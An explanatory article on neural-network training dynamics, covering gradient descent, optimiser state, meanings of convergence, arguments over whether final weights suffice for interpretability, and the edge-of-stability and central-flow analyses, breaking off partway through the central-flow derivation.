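# Training dynamics versus final weights in explaining neural networks

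## How training moves a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or text, combines it with the weights over a series of layers, and outputs a prediction. A training algorithm starts with random weights and changes them slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps, so that the predictions fit a collection of examples better. The study of training dynamics covers the sequence of weights that a network passes through, called its trajectory, and what makes that sequence settle, stall or diverge.

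Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, mostly studies only the final weights and, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), largely treats a trained model as static. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI has to study that process. Whether they are right depends on what the sequence of weights during training contains that the final weights don't, and judging this requires some understanding of how training produces that sequence.

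### Gradient descent

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a training run: an architecture (the form of the function), data, a task, and a learning rule with its starting weights. An experimenter can inspect all of these and record every weight and gradient at every step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues think the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than hidden information.

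The task takes the form of a loss, L(w), a single number that measures how badly the network with weights w fits the examples. Its gradient, ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

Here t counts steps and η is the learning rate, which scales the size of every step.

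A network with two weights illustrates this. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it is trained to output 1 when the input is 1. If the loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the gradient is ((w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁). Training starts at (2, 0), where the output is 0, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (0, −2). A step with η = 0.1 therefore leads to (2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.18. The next step leads to (2.012, 0.32), where the loss is 0.063. The weights eventually settle near (2.04, 0.49), but any other pair whose product is 1 would fit the example equally well.

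In practice, calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes too much computation, so the algorithm estimates it from a small random sample called a mini-batch. This sampling makes each step somewhat noisy. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The experimenter picks the hyperparameters, which are settings the network does not learn, such as the learning rate and the batch size.

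The learning rate usually varies over a run according to a schedule. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), for example, it climbs in a straight line for the first fiftieth of training and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Most large runs also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, writes the resulting update, in the notation used here, as

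w(t+1) = w(t) − ηg(t) − ηλw(t)

where g(t) is the mini-batch gradient and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η and λ both at 0.1, each weight loses 1% of its value per step before the gradient has any say.

### Curvature and sharpness

The gradient gives the slope at a point. How quickly the slope changes as the weights move is a separate matter, and the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives, records it. For the two-weight network the table is

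| | change in w₁ | change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **slope in w₁** | w₂² | 2w₁w₂ − 1 |
| **slope in w₂** | 2w₁w₂ − 1 | w₁² |

Each eigenvalue of a Hessian is the curvature of the loss along a particular direction, the matching eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards the most.

Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the eigenvalues of this table are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of perfect solutions, where the loss does not change. The sharpness is the other eigenvalue, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). These two networks give the same output for every input, but the loss curves more than twice as sharply at the second. This difference affects training because, on a quadratic loss, gradient descent overshoots by growing amounts along any direction whose curvature exceeds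 2/η.

### Gradient flow

As the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to match, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). The loss never rises along this curve, because its rate of change is −‖∇L(w)‖², the negative of the squared length of the gradient.

Theorists like gradient flow because they can sometimes solve it exactly. Simon and colleagues describe a body of such results for deep linear networks, the family to which the two-weight example belongs. In the example, the quantity w₁² − w₂² stays constant along the flow, so a start at (2, 0) must end where w₁² − w₂² = 4 and w₁w₂ = 1. Gradient descent from the same start ends somewhere else, and the gap widens with the learning rate:

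| Learning rate | End of the run | Sharpness there |
|---|---|---|
| towards 0 (gradient flow) | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 |
| 1 | none: (2, 2), (−4, −4), (56, 56) and onwards | – |

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) write that gradient flow is the standard continuous-time model of gradient descent, but that it approximates the training of deep networks poorly once the steps are large relative to the curvature of the loss.

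### Adam and the full state of a run

Plain gradient descent carries nothing from one step to the next except the weights. The optimisers that train language models carry more. The commonest is Adam, usually in the variant AdamW, and Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, set out its update in full. For each weight it stores two running averages, m of past gradients and v of past squared gradients:

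m(t+1) = β₁m(t) + (1 − β₁)g(t)

v(t+1) = β₂v(t) + (1 − β₂)g(t)²

w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)w(t) − η m̂(t+1) / (√v̂(t+1) + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, which makes them too small early in training; later the correction has little effect. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Roughly, m supplies the direction of the step, and v shortens the step for any weight whose gradients have recently been large.

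The weights alone are not enough to predict the next training step. Suppose that in three runs, all well past their first steps, a certain weight has the value 2 and receives a gradient of 1. The learning rate is 0.01 and there is no weight decay. In the first run, m = 1 and v = 1, and the weight moves down to 1.99. In the second, m = −1 and v = 1, and the weight moves up to 2.008 because the new gradient has not yet outweighed past gradients that pointed the other way. In the third, m = 1 but v = 100 after a period of large gradients, and the weight moves only to 1.999.

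Liu and colleagues therefore define the state of a run as the triple (w, m, v). They also found, in an experiment on a 77-million-parameter language model, that the two averages mattered as much as the weights. At each of ten points in training, they nudged either the weights, m or v by about one part in 100,000, then continued the nudged and original runs on identical data. After 200 steps, the updates of the two runs differed, on average, by 51% of the original update's size when they had nudged the weights or m, and by 53% when they had nudged v.

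The next step depends on the triple (w, m, v), the next mini-batch and the learning rate set by the schedule. A complete description of a run therefore consists of the triple, the data still to come and the schedule. Together these determine the rest of the trajectory, apart from rounding differences in the hardware.

Engineers need more than the weights to resume a training run properly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one step, sometimes with the optimiser state (m and v, in Adam's case). Large runs need checkpoints because machines break. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 processors had a failure every 2.8 hours. The paper stresses that restarting such a run properly requires the optimiser state, and it also includes random seeds and configuration data in a full checkpoint. *FastPersist*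 (2024) adds the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

The optimiser state is by far the largest part of a full checkpoint. For a model with 7 billion weights, Maurya and colleagues measured 13 gigabytes of weights and 82 gigabytes of optimiser state. A checkpoint that holds only the weights is therefore about a seventh of the full size. It is enough to compute the loss, gradient or sharpness at that step, but not to continue the original run.

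### What "converged" can mean

In optimisation theory, an algorithm is usually said to converge when it reaches an ε-stationary point, where the length of the gradient is no more than some small number ε. By this standard the two-weight network converges at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4, but large networks often do not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found that the loss levelled off within each period of constant learning rate while the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same. A smaller learning rate made the gradient larger. They extended one run to 300 passes through the data and saw no clear progress after about the fiftieth, so short training does not explain the result. A language model behaved the same way, although the gradient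 did go to zero on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image set.

*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports a similar split. With good optimisers, the gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, hardly shrank for GPT-2, and grew on ImageNet. Training was still making progress in the last two cases, so a small gradient is a poor test of whether a large run has finished. The results differ partly because the gradient's length also depends on the settings of the run. Defazio found that it more than doubled towards the end of a long language-model run, and traced the rise to an interaction between weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

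Practitioners mostly use convergence in a weaker sense, to mean that the loss has gone flat, which can happen while the weights are still moving. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two weights, the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent stops at a point. At 0.04 it moves among a few points indefinitely, so the loss averaged over time stabilizes but the gradient never vanishes. Weights can also keep moving without such a cycle. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found large movements through flat regions of weight space while the loss appeared to have converged. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, can approach zero but never reach it. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) shows that, under this loss, the overall size of the weights keeps growing slowly long after the loss is close to zero.

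Under the third meaning, a network's predictions have converged if more training, or a slightly different run, would not change them. The loss is an average over many predictions, so it can hide large changes in individual ones. When Liu and colleagues slightly changed the weights at one especially sensitive step, the two runs had almost the same loss 200 steps later but disagreed on the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in 35.7% of cases. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares whole runs that differ only in their seed. Their outputs become more similar at some stages of training and less similar again at others, and on some kinds of word the finished models agree less than they did before training began.

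Developers usually stop training large language models deliberately before the first of these conditions holds. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that the best use of a fixed computing budget was to train a very large model and stop well short of convergence. Runs have since become much longer. According to *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), some current models are trained at more than 30 times the Chinchilla ratio, an influential estimate of how much text per weight makes the best use of computing power. (The comparison counts only the weights that are active for a given token.) But experimenters still choose when these longer runs end. With a cosine schedule, they have to choose the last step in advance, and training ends there regardless of the gradient. "Final weights" therefore means the weights at the end of the run, whether or not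 they have converged.

### Three questions about a trained network

Three questions about a network are easily confused. The first is how the finished network computes its answers. The second is why training produced that network and not a different one that fits the data equally well. Biderman and colleagues distinguish the first two when they complain that most work on the mechanisms inside networks addresses "what computations does this model perform?" and leaves aside why those computations developed. The third is why the training run converged or failed. Cohen and colleagues study this question for gradient descent in general, which they can do without considering what the network has learned to compute.

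The finished two-weight network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, which together leave the input unchanged. This can be read off the final weights. The network ended at (1.83, 0.55) rather than (2.04, 0.49) because the learning rate was 0.4 rather than 0.1. This can't be determined from the final weights alone, since other starting points and learning rates can lead to the same weights. The run with a learning rate of 1 failed because its second step overshot the valley and landed where the slopes were even steeper, so every later step was larger than the one before.

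## What final weights can and cannot explain

The two-weight run that diverged is easy to explain, because anyone can follow its steps by hand. Explaining the failure of a large run in the same way would require a record of its training. The argument that the final weights are no substitute for such a record has three premises:

1. To explain why a run converged or failed is to cite causes that acted during the run.
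2. Some of those causes leave no trace in the final weights, or leave a trace that fits several different histories.
3. Experimenters can measure and alter those causes while training is under way.

An engineer might object to the first premise that the cause of a failure is often in place before the first step: the learning rate was too high, and there is nothing more to say. But in the two-weight network, the same learning rate of 0.4 has very different effects depending on where the run starts. (On a quadratic loss, the limit for stability at this rate would be a sharpness of 2/0.4 = 5.)

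| Start | Sharpness at the start | Outcome at a learning rate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4.24 | settles at (1.83, 0.55) |
| (3, 0) | 9.11 | overshoots several times, then settles at (−0.93, −1.07) |
| (4, 0) | 16.06 | diverges |

In the run from (3, 0), the loss climbs from 0.5 to 9.5 in two steps before it falls again. The starting sharpness is above the limit of 5 both in this run and in the one that diverges, so exceeding the limit does not by itself determine whether a run diverges. The outcomes differ because the overshooting steps land in different places. Someone who explains the divergence by saying "the learning rate was too high" is making a claim, in shorthand, about what those steps did.

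The learning rate, the starting weights and the training example together determine the whole run, but listing them doesn't show which ones mattered, or how. Theory sometimes offers a shortcut. Under gradient flow, w₁² − w₂² stays constant, so this network's end point can be calculated directly from its start. Even that constancy is a fact about how the weights move. The first premise still holds, mostly because it is close to a definition of the question.

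The second premise holds even for the two-weight network. The run from (3, 0) overshoots on its way to (−0.93, −1.07), while a run from (0, −0.53) with a tiny learning rate moves smoothly to the same pair, and its loss never rises. The final weights of a large run also don't record the order of the data, which can matter. Biderman and colleagues discuss data attribution, the attempt to find the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Examples that a network meets later in training influence it more, so the answer depends on what the method holds fixed. Some methods estimate what an example would contribute if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, and others estimate what it contributed to one actual run, but researchers often confuse the two.

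Final weights do contain some evidence of the past. The difficulty is to tell leftovers from working parts.

### Saphra's evolutionary argument

Naomi Saphra bases her argument in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) on this difficulty. The title is her term for methods that look only at the finished network and ignore how it developed. She writes that for centuries Europeans saw a bird that fed a cuckoo's chick as a model of Christian hospitality, and that they could recognize the bird was being tricked only once they understood how cuckoos evolved. Researchers who find a tidy pattern in a finished network are similarly tempted to invent a purpose for it.

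Biology suggests other explanations. The pattern may have been useful early in training and now be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may also be a side effect that never did anything, which is how Saphra describes junk DNA. Features can also depend on one another, as complex eyes could develop only after simple light sensing, or compete, as when an animal with a strong sense of smell relies less on sight. Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution, but features can still become vestigial under it. Once a feature stops affecting the loss, the gradient no longer acts on it, so little besides weight decay will remove it.

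In one of Saphra's examples, some language models represent two words more similarly when the words are close together in the sentence's grammatical tree. This could be because the model processes sentences hierarchically, but it could also be only because words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. The finished model is consistent with both explanations. Saphra finds the hierarchical one more convincing for some models because they learn local relations first, and they learn long-range relations more easily when these can build on short, familiar phrases.

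Another example comes from her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate basins, or low regions of the loss. But they could not rule out from the finished models alone that one cluster was an earlier stage that the slower runs had not yet left, so they looked at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly tied to it as training went on, which supports the trapping explanation, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

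She recommends repeating any analysis of a finished network on several earlier checkpoints. This takes little extra work when the checkpoints already exist, as they do for the public language models MultiBERTs and Pythia.

### Class-selective neurons

In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra illustrates the danger of skipping this step with neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. Saphra says that preventing a network from developing these neurons improves its performance, even though their presence might suggest that the network needs them. The experimental results are more mixed than Saphra's description implies.

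Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured the selectivity of each neuron with an index:

SI = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average response to the class that activates it most, and b is its average response to all other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A neuron that responds with 3 to cats and 1 to everything else has an index of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos then built the index into the training loss:

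loss = cross-entropy − α × (average SI)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers trained 20 networks with different seeds for each value of α. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective to classify anything.

Their clearest result came from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With α = −1, the average selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy on unseen images rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Beyond −3.5, accuracy fell further as the penalty grew stronger. The penalty did not improve accuracy in two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet20 lost more than half of its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and nearly all of it with a drop of about 2%. A network modelled on VGG16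 lost about 1% in accuracy when its selectivity fell tenfold. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalised networks had kept their selectivity by spreading it over combinations of neurons, where the index would miss it. The most selective combinations they could find also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had learned a different solution. The extra term may have slowed training. ResNet18 needed 35 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 95% of its best accuracy without it, and up to 51 with moderate penalties or rewards. But the schedule cut the learning rate at epochs 35 and 50, which probably affected both numbers.

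These networks evidently learn more selectivity than they need. To find out why they learn it at all, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked it through training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They used ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet dataset. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply within the first few thousand batches and fell back over the next few epochs, while in the last layers it stayed high. Switching off the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, though it always did less damage than switching off neurons at random.

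They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers at different times, using a much stronger penalty of α = −20:

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| from the start, for 60 epochs | lower accuracy, with no recovery |
| from the start, for four epochs | recovery by about epoch 20 |
| from any of epochs 1 to 5 onwards | accuracy close to that of an unpenalised network |

The harm therefore depended on the penalty acting during the first epoch. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference to ResNet-50 even when applied from the start. "Vestigial" seems a fair description of the selectivity that remains in the early and middle layers of the finished network. Saphra's stronger statement, that suppressing selectivity improves performance, holds for only one of Leavitt and Morcos's three networks, and only for moderate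 penalties.

It is less certain that early selectivity helps the network learn. A strong penalty on a freshly initialised network could disrupt training for other reasons. Ranadive and colleagues found that rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also did harm, and that the penalised networks at first predicted a few classes far too often. Testing an equally strong penalty on an irrelevant property would help to separate these explanations. They suggest that the network is almost linear at first, so later layers can use crude class detectors in the early layers as a shortcut, but call this speculation. The recovery after four epochs suggests that losing the early peak delays learning but does no lasting damage.

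The trained ResNet-50 is the most telling case for the second premise. Switching off its selective neurons correctly shows that most of them do little, but it cannot distinguish neurons that never mattered from neurons that mattered only in the first epoch. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and it concerns how well networks learn more than whether their training runs diverge.

### What editing a finished network establishes

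Researchers who study final weights have a good reply to Saphra. Many of them run controlled experiments on the finished network. They switch off a neuron or force it to take another value, keep the input and everything else the same, and record how the output changes. This establishes a cause regardless of how the network developed.

Saphra accepts much of this. In the interview, she describes a neuron that becomes active when a model is about to write French, and that makes the model write more French if someone turns it up. She says this partly answers how the model works but doesn't explain why it works that way. In her essay for The Gradient, she also allows that some claims need no history, just as even ancient humans could tell that eyes see. Examples include the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property or that a model contains some piece of information.

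Research on training often relies on finished networks too. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically track the growth of a mechanism with a progress measure, a number that changes gradually as the mechanism forms. They often would not know what to look for without the final network, so they usually take apart the completed mechanism to design one, then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

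Saphra counters the editing argument by saying that an edit can show that a neuron matters without showing what it does. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may interact so strongly with the rest of the model that interfering with it would disturb many things. An edit can also push a network into states that never arose in training, where its behaviour may be erratic. Leavitt and Morcos point out the opposite risk. When several neurons do the same job, removing one changes little, even if the job is essential. They also cite earlier work in which removing class-selective neurons lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, often leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

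Experimenters can deal with much of this by editing more carefully, for example by removing neurons in groups and checking the effect on each class separately. But no edit to a finished network can test what its training depended on, because the training is over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same distinction. Removing a component from the final model shows that an ability needs it at that checkpoint. To test the stronger claim that the ability developed because the component formed, experimenters have to interfere with its formation, as they did with the selectivity penalties.

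The results of an edit may not carry over to other networks. Biderman and colleagues note that when researchers find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they usually do not know whether it exists at intermediate training steps or in a copy trained from a different random seed.

Observing a training run cannot establish causes on its own, however. Saphra suggests that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together, and she mentions a language model whose grammar improved just after a certain internal structure formed. Such timing narrows the candidates, but a third change could have produced both. "Causal claims require interventions!" she writes, and she applies this to existing claims about training as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later changes in behaviour is retrospective,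 meaning that researchers chose the internal signal after they had seen the outcome.

The third premise, that the necessary experiments are possible, matters here. In a forked run, experimenters start two or more continuations from the same checkpoint, change a single factor such as data order, and compare the results. The continuations share their history up to the fork, so a difference larger than ordinary random variation must come from the change.

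Anyone with a small network can do this, but access is limited for the largest models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely give researchers access to intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one run of a large model is rarer still. Repeated runs show which differences are due to chance. Saphra has also studied those chance differences, comparing many seeds to look for internal structures that correlate with particular ways of generalising. So for the most capable models, the third premise describes what their developers could do more than what outside researchers can do now.

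### A mechanics of training

Simon and colleagues propose dividing the work of explaining neural networks between two sciences. The first, which they call learning mechanics, would describe training much as physics describes motion. Weights move through the space of possible weights as objects move through physical space, and gradients transmit the forces. Researchers would use the theory to make numerical predictions about summary quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, and test them in experiments. The theory would not describe most individual weights, just as the physics of large systems does not describe individual particles.

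They think such a theory is already taking shape. Their evidence includes networks simple enough to solve exactly, mathematical limits such as infinite width, and simple laws that summary quantities follow in experiments. Theorists have also separated the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, and networks with different architectures and data repeatedly show similar behaviour.

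The second science is mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks. Simon and colleagues compare it to biology and learning mechanics to the underlying physics. They leave the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to a kind of psychology. They separate learning mechanics from interpretability because meaning is hard to capture in formulas. Nobody can write down a function that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, so a mathematical theory of training is unlikely to explain by itself what a cat-detecting neuron represents.

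Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity, or that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. It might also explain why particular mechanisms form, and Simon and colleagues adopt Saphra's comparison with evolution on this point. In return, interpretability gives theorists well-described phenomena to explain. Theorists have already worked on the wave-like features that some networks learn when solving algebraic problems.

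This is still largely a research programme. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning practice, and they expect that reaching large language models will take considerable time. One of the more useful results so far is a rule for adjusting hyperparameters to a network's width, which lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. But the supporting theory describes networks of unlimited width and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at practical sizes.

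## Why gradient descent converges despite instability

Two of the two-weight network's runs at a learning rate of 0.4 started with a sharpness above the limit of 5, and one of them still converged. In experiments on large networks that compute each gradient over the whole dataset, the sharpness usually climbs to the stability limit and stays there for thousands of steps, yet the loss keeps falling. Researchers now understand fairly well why these runs don't diverge, but less well why the sharpness climbs.

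### The 2/η threshold

The limit comes from the simplest possible loss, a quadratic in one weight:

L(w) = ½S(w − w*)²

Here w* is the best value of the weight and S is the curvature, which is the same everywhere. The slope at w is S(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent gives

w(t+1) − w* = (1 − ηS)(w(t) − w*)

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηS. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and grows if S exceeds 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20:

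| Curvature S | Factor per step | Size of the error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | zero after the first step |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.005 times the original |
| 20 | −1 | unchanged |
| 21 | −1.1 | 117 times the original |

Because the factors are negative, each step overshoots the minimum. The overshoots get smaller at S = 19 and larger at S = 21.

A quadratic in many weights behaves like a collection of these one-weight problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent diverges if the curvature along any one of them exceeds the threshold. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and gradient descent converges. At 0.11, the threshold is 18.2, so gradient descent diverges along the first direction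 even as it converges along the second.

Classical theory gives a similar guarantee for losses that are not quadratic, such as a neural network's. If the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least ½η(2 − ηℓ) times the squared length of the gradient. This amount is positive only when η is below 2/ℓ. The guarantee would therefore explain successful training if the sharpness stayed below 2/η from start to finish.

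### What happens in real networks

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested this by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They first trained it at a learning rate of 2/600, which was small enough to keep the run stable throughout. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly. They call this tendency progressive sharpening.

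Sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 in a VGG image classifier trained with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow. The learning rate would have to be below about 0.0009 to keep the threshold above that peak.

They then trained the smaller network at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew as they do on a quadratic. For about 200 steps, the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably. The loss spiked about 215 steps after the crossing.

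The loss then came back down, though on a quadratic the run would have diverged. It kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. The researchers saw it at a range of learning rates, with squared-error and cross-entropy losses, and on several architectures. Simon and colleagues now list it among deep learning's simple empirical laws.

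Two further experiments make a coincidence unlikely. In one, the researchers waited until a run with a learning rate of 2/200 had settled at the edge, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. In the other, they added momentum, which carries over a fraction β of each step to the next. For the standard form of momentum, the threshold on a quadratic moves to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there instead. (Adam has its own version of the threshold.)

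Engineers could avoid the edge of stability with a smaller learning rate, but training would take more steps. With cross-entropy, the small network needed 3,700 steps at a rate that kept it stable and 1,000 at a larger one. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the stable rates were unreasonably small.

### Self-stabilisation

The quadratic model correctly predicts that the oscillation will start, but not that it will stop. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) found that the cubic term of the Taylor expansion explains why it stops.

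Suppose the weights oscillate around a central point w̄ and are currently displaced from it by x along the sharpest direction u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second pushes the weights back across the valley and produces the oscillation. It changes sign with x, so it mostly cancels over two steps. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss and contains ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. This term doesn't cancel, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. Each step also moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S, which lowers the sharpness.

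The loss can be pictured as a valley that narrows in one direction. Along the bottom, it may slope gently down towards the narrow end. High on the walls, the loss is greater where the valley is narrower, so going downhill also moves the weights towards the wide end, where the valley is flatter. This movement gets stronger the further up the walls the weights bounce.

Damian and colleagues reduce this to two equations. Let s be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then

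x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηs)x(t)

s(t+1) ≈ s(t) + η(p − ½qx(t)²)

where p = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which going downhill raises the sharpness, and q = ‖∇S‖² sets the strength of the restoring effect. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once s is positive, the oscillation grows exponentially. When x² passes 2p/q, the sharpness starts to fall, and it keeps falling until s is negative. The oscillation then dies down, and the cycle starts again. After a change of variables, these are the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The oscillation plays the predator, since it grows when there is excess sharpness and reduces that excess as it grows.

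The equations also show why gradient descent does not stabilize itself on a quadratic. The curvature is constant, so ∇S and q are zero and nothing opposes the growing oscillation.

The proof's two main assumptions are that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold while the others stay clearly below it. The proof also describes a run that approaches the threshold from below. The two-weight run from (4, 0) began at more than three times its threshold, where the first overshoots are too large for a local expansion, so the theory does not guarantee that such a run will recover.

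### A worked example

A loss with two variables is enough to show the whole cycle:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy

The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley, and y is the curvature across it, which is almost exactly the sharpness while x is small. The term −cy tilts the floor downwards in the direction of larger y, so going downhill means moving into a narrower part of the valley. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the updates are

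x(t+1) = (1 − 0.1y(t))x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.001 − 0.05x(t)²

The threshold is again 20. A run from x = 0.1 and y = 19.9 goes roughly as follows:

| Step | y | Size of x | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.90 | 0.10 | the oscillation shrinks while y rises |
| 130 | 20.00 | 0.05 | y crosses the threshold and the oscillation starts to grow |
| 290 | 20.11 | 0.14 | the oscillation is now large enough to stop the rise in y |
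| 370 | 20.00 | 0.27 | y crosses back and the oscillation starts to shrink |
| 460 | 19.89 | 0.14 | the oscillation is too small to keep pushing y down |

After about 490 steps, the run is nearly back where it started. Since y has hardly changed over the cycle, its gains of 0.001 per step and its losses of 0.05x² per step must have almost cancelled. The average of x² is therefore very close to 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, which is 2c and also the balance point 2p/q, because here p = c and q = 1.

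*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) analyses almost the same function as this toy loss and finds that its cycles slowly grow. In the run above, each cycle is about 5% larger than the last. Adding a sufficiently large multiple of x³ to the loss makes the cycles shrink instead. The swings in sharpness of real networks do seem to die down while only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, but Berthier leaves open which feature of their losses causes this.

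The feedback can fail if it starts too late, which depends partly on the starting point. From x = 0.1 and y = 19, the oscillation shrinks for about 1,000 steps before y reaches 20, leaving x at around 10⁻²⁴. y then climbs just past 21 before the oscillation is large enough to stop it. In a similar experiment by Berthier, the delayed correction was so strong that the run diverged. Adding a slight sideways slope to the loss prevented this by keeping x from vanishing. Berthier conjectures that self-stabilisation always needs some small disturbance, which noise or rounding errors could supply.

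### The central flow

When several directions oscillate at once, the motion is often chaotic and each swing is hard to follow. In their paper on central flows, Cohen, Damian and colleagues follow the average path instead. In the toy loss, x changes constantly but the average of x² is easy to calculate, which suggests why this approach might work.

For one unstable direction, they write the weights as w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the average position, and x averages to zero over a short stretch of training. Let σ² be the average of x². Averaging the Taylor expansion removes the term in x and leaves

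average gradient ≈ ∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S(w̄)

The average position therefore moves approximately according to

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where one unit of time corresponds to one step. This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness, and the only unknown is σ². To find it, Cohen, Damian and colleagues calculate how fast the sharpness changes along this path:

dS/dt = −η∇L·∇S − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the effect of the oscillation. In experiments the sharpness stays close to 2/η, so they set dS/dt to zero, which gives

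σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²

For the toy loss, ∇L·∇S is −c on the valley floor and ‖∇S‖² is 1, so the formula gives 2c again.

Putting σ² back into the equation of motion produces the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L − ((∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

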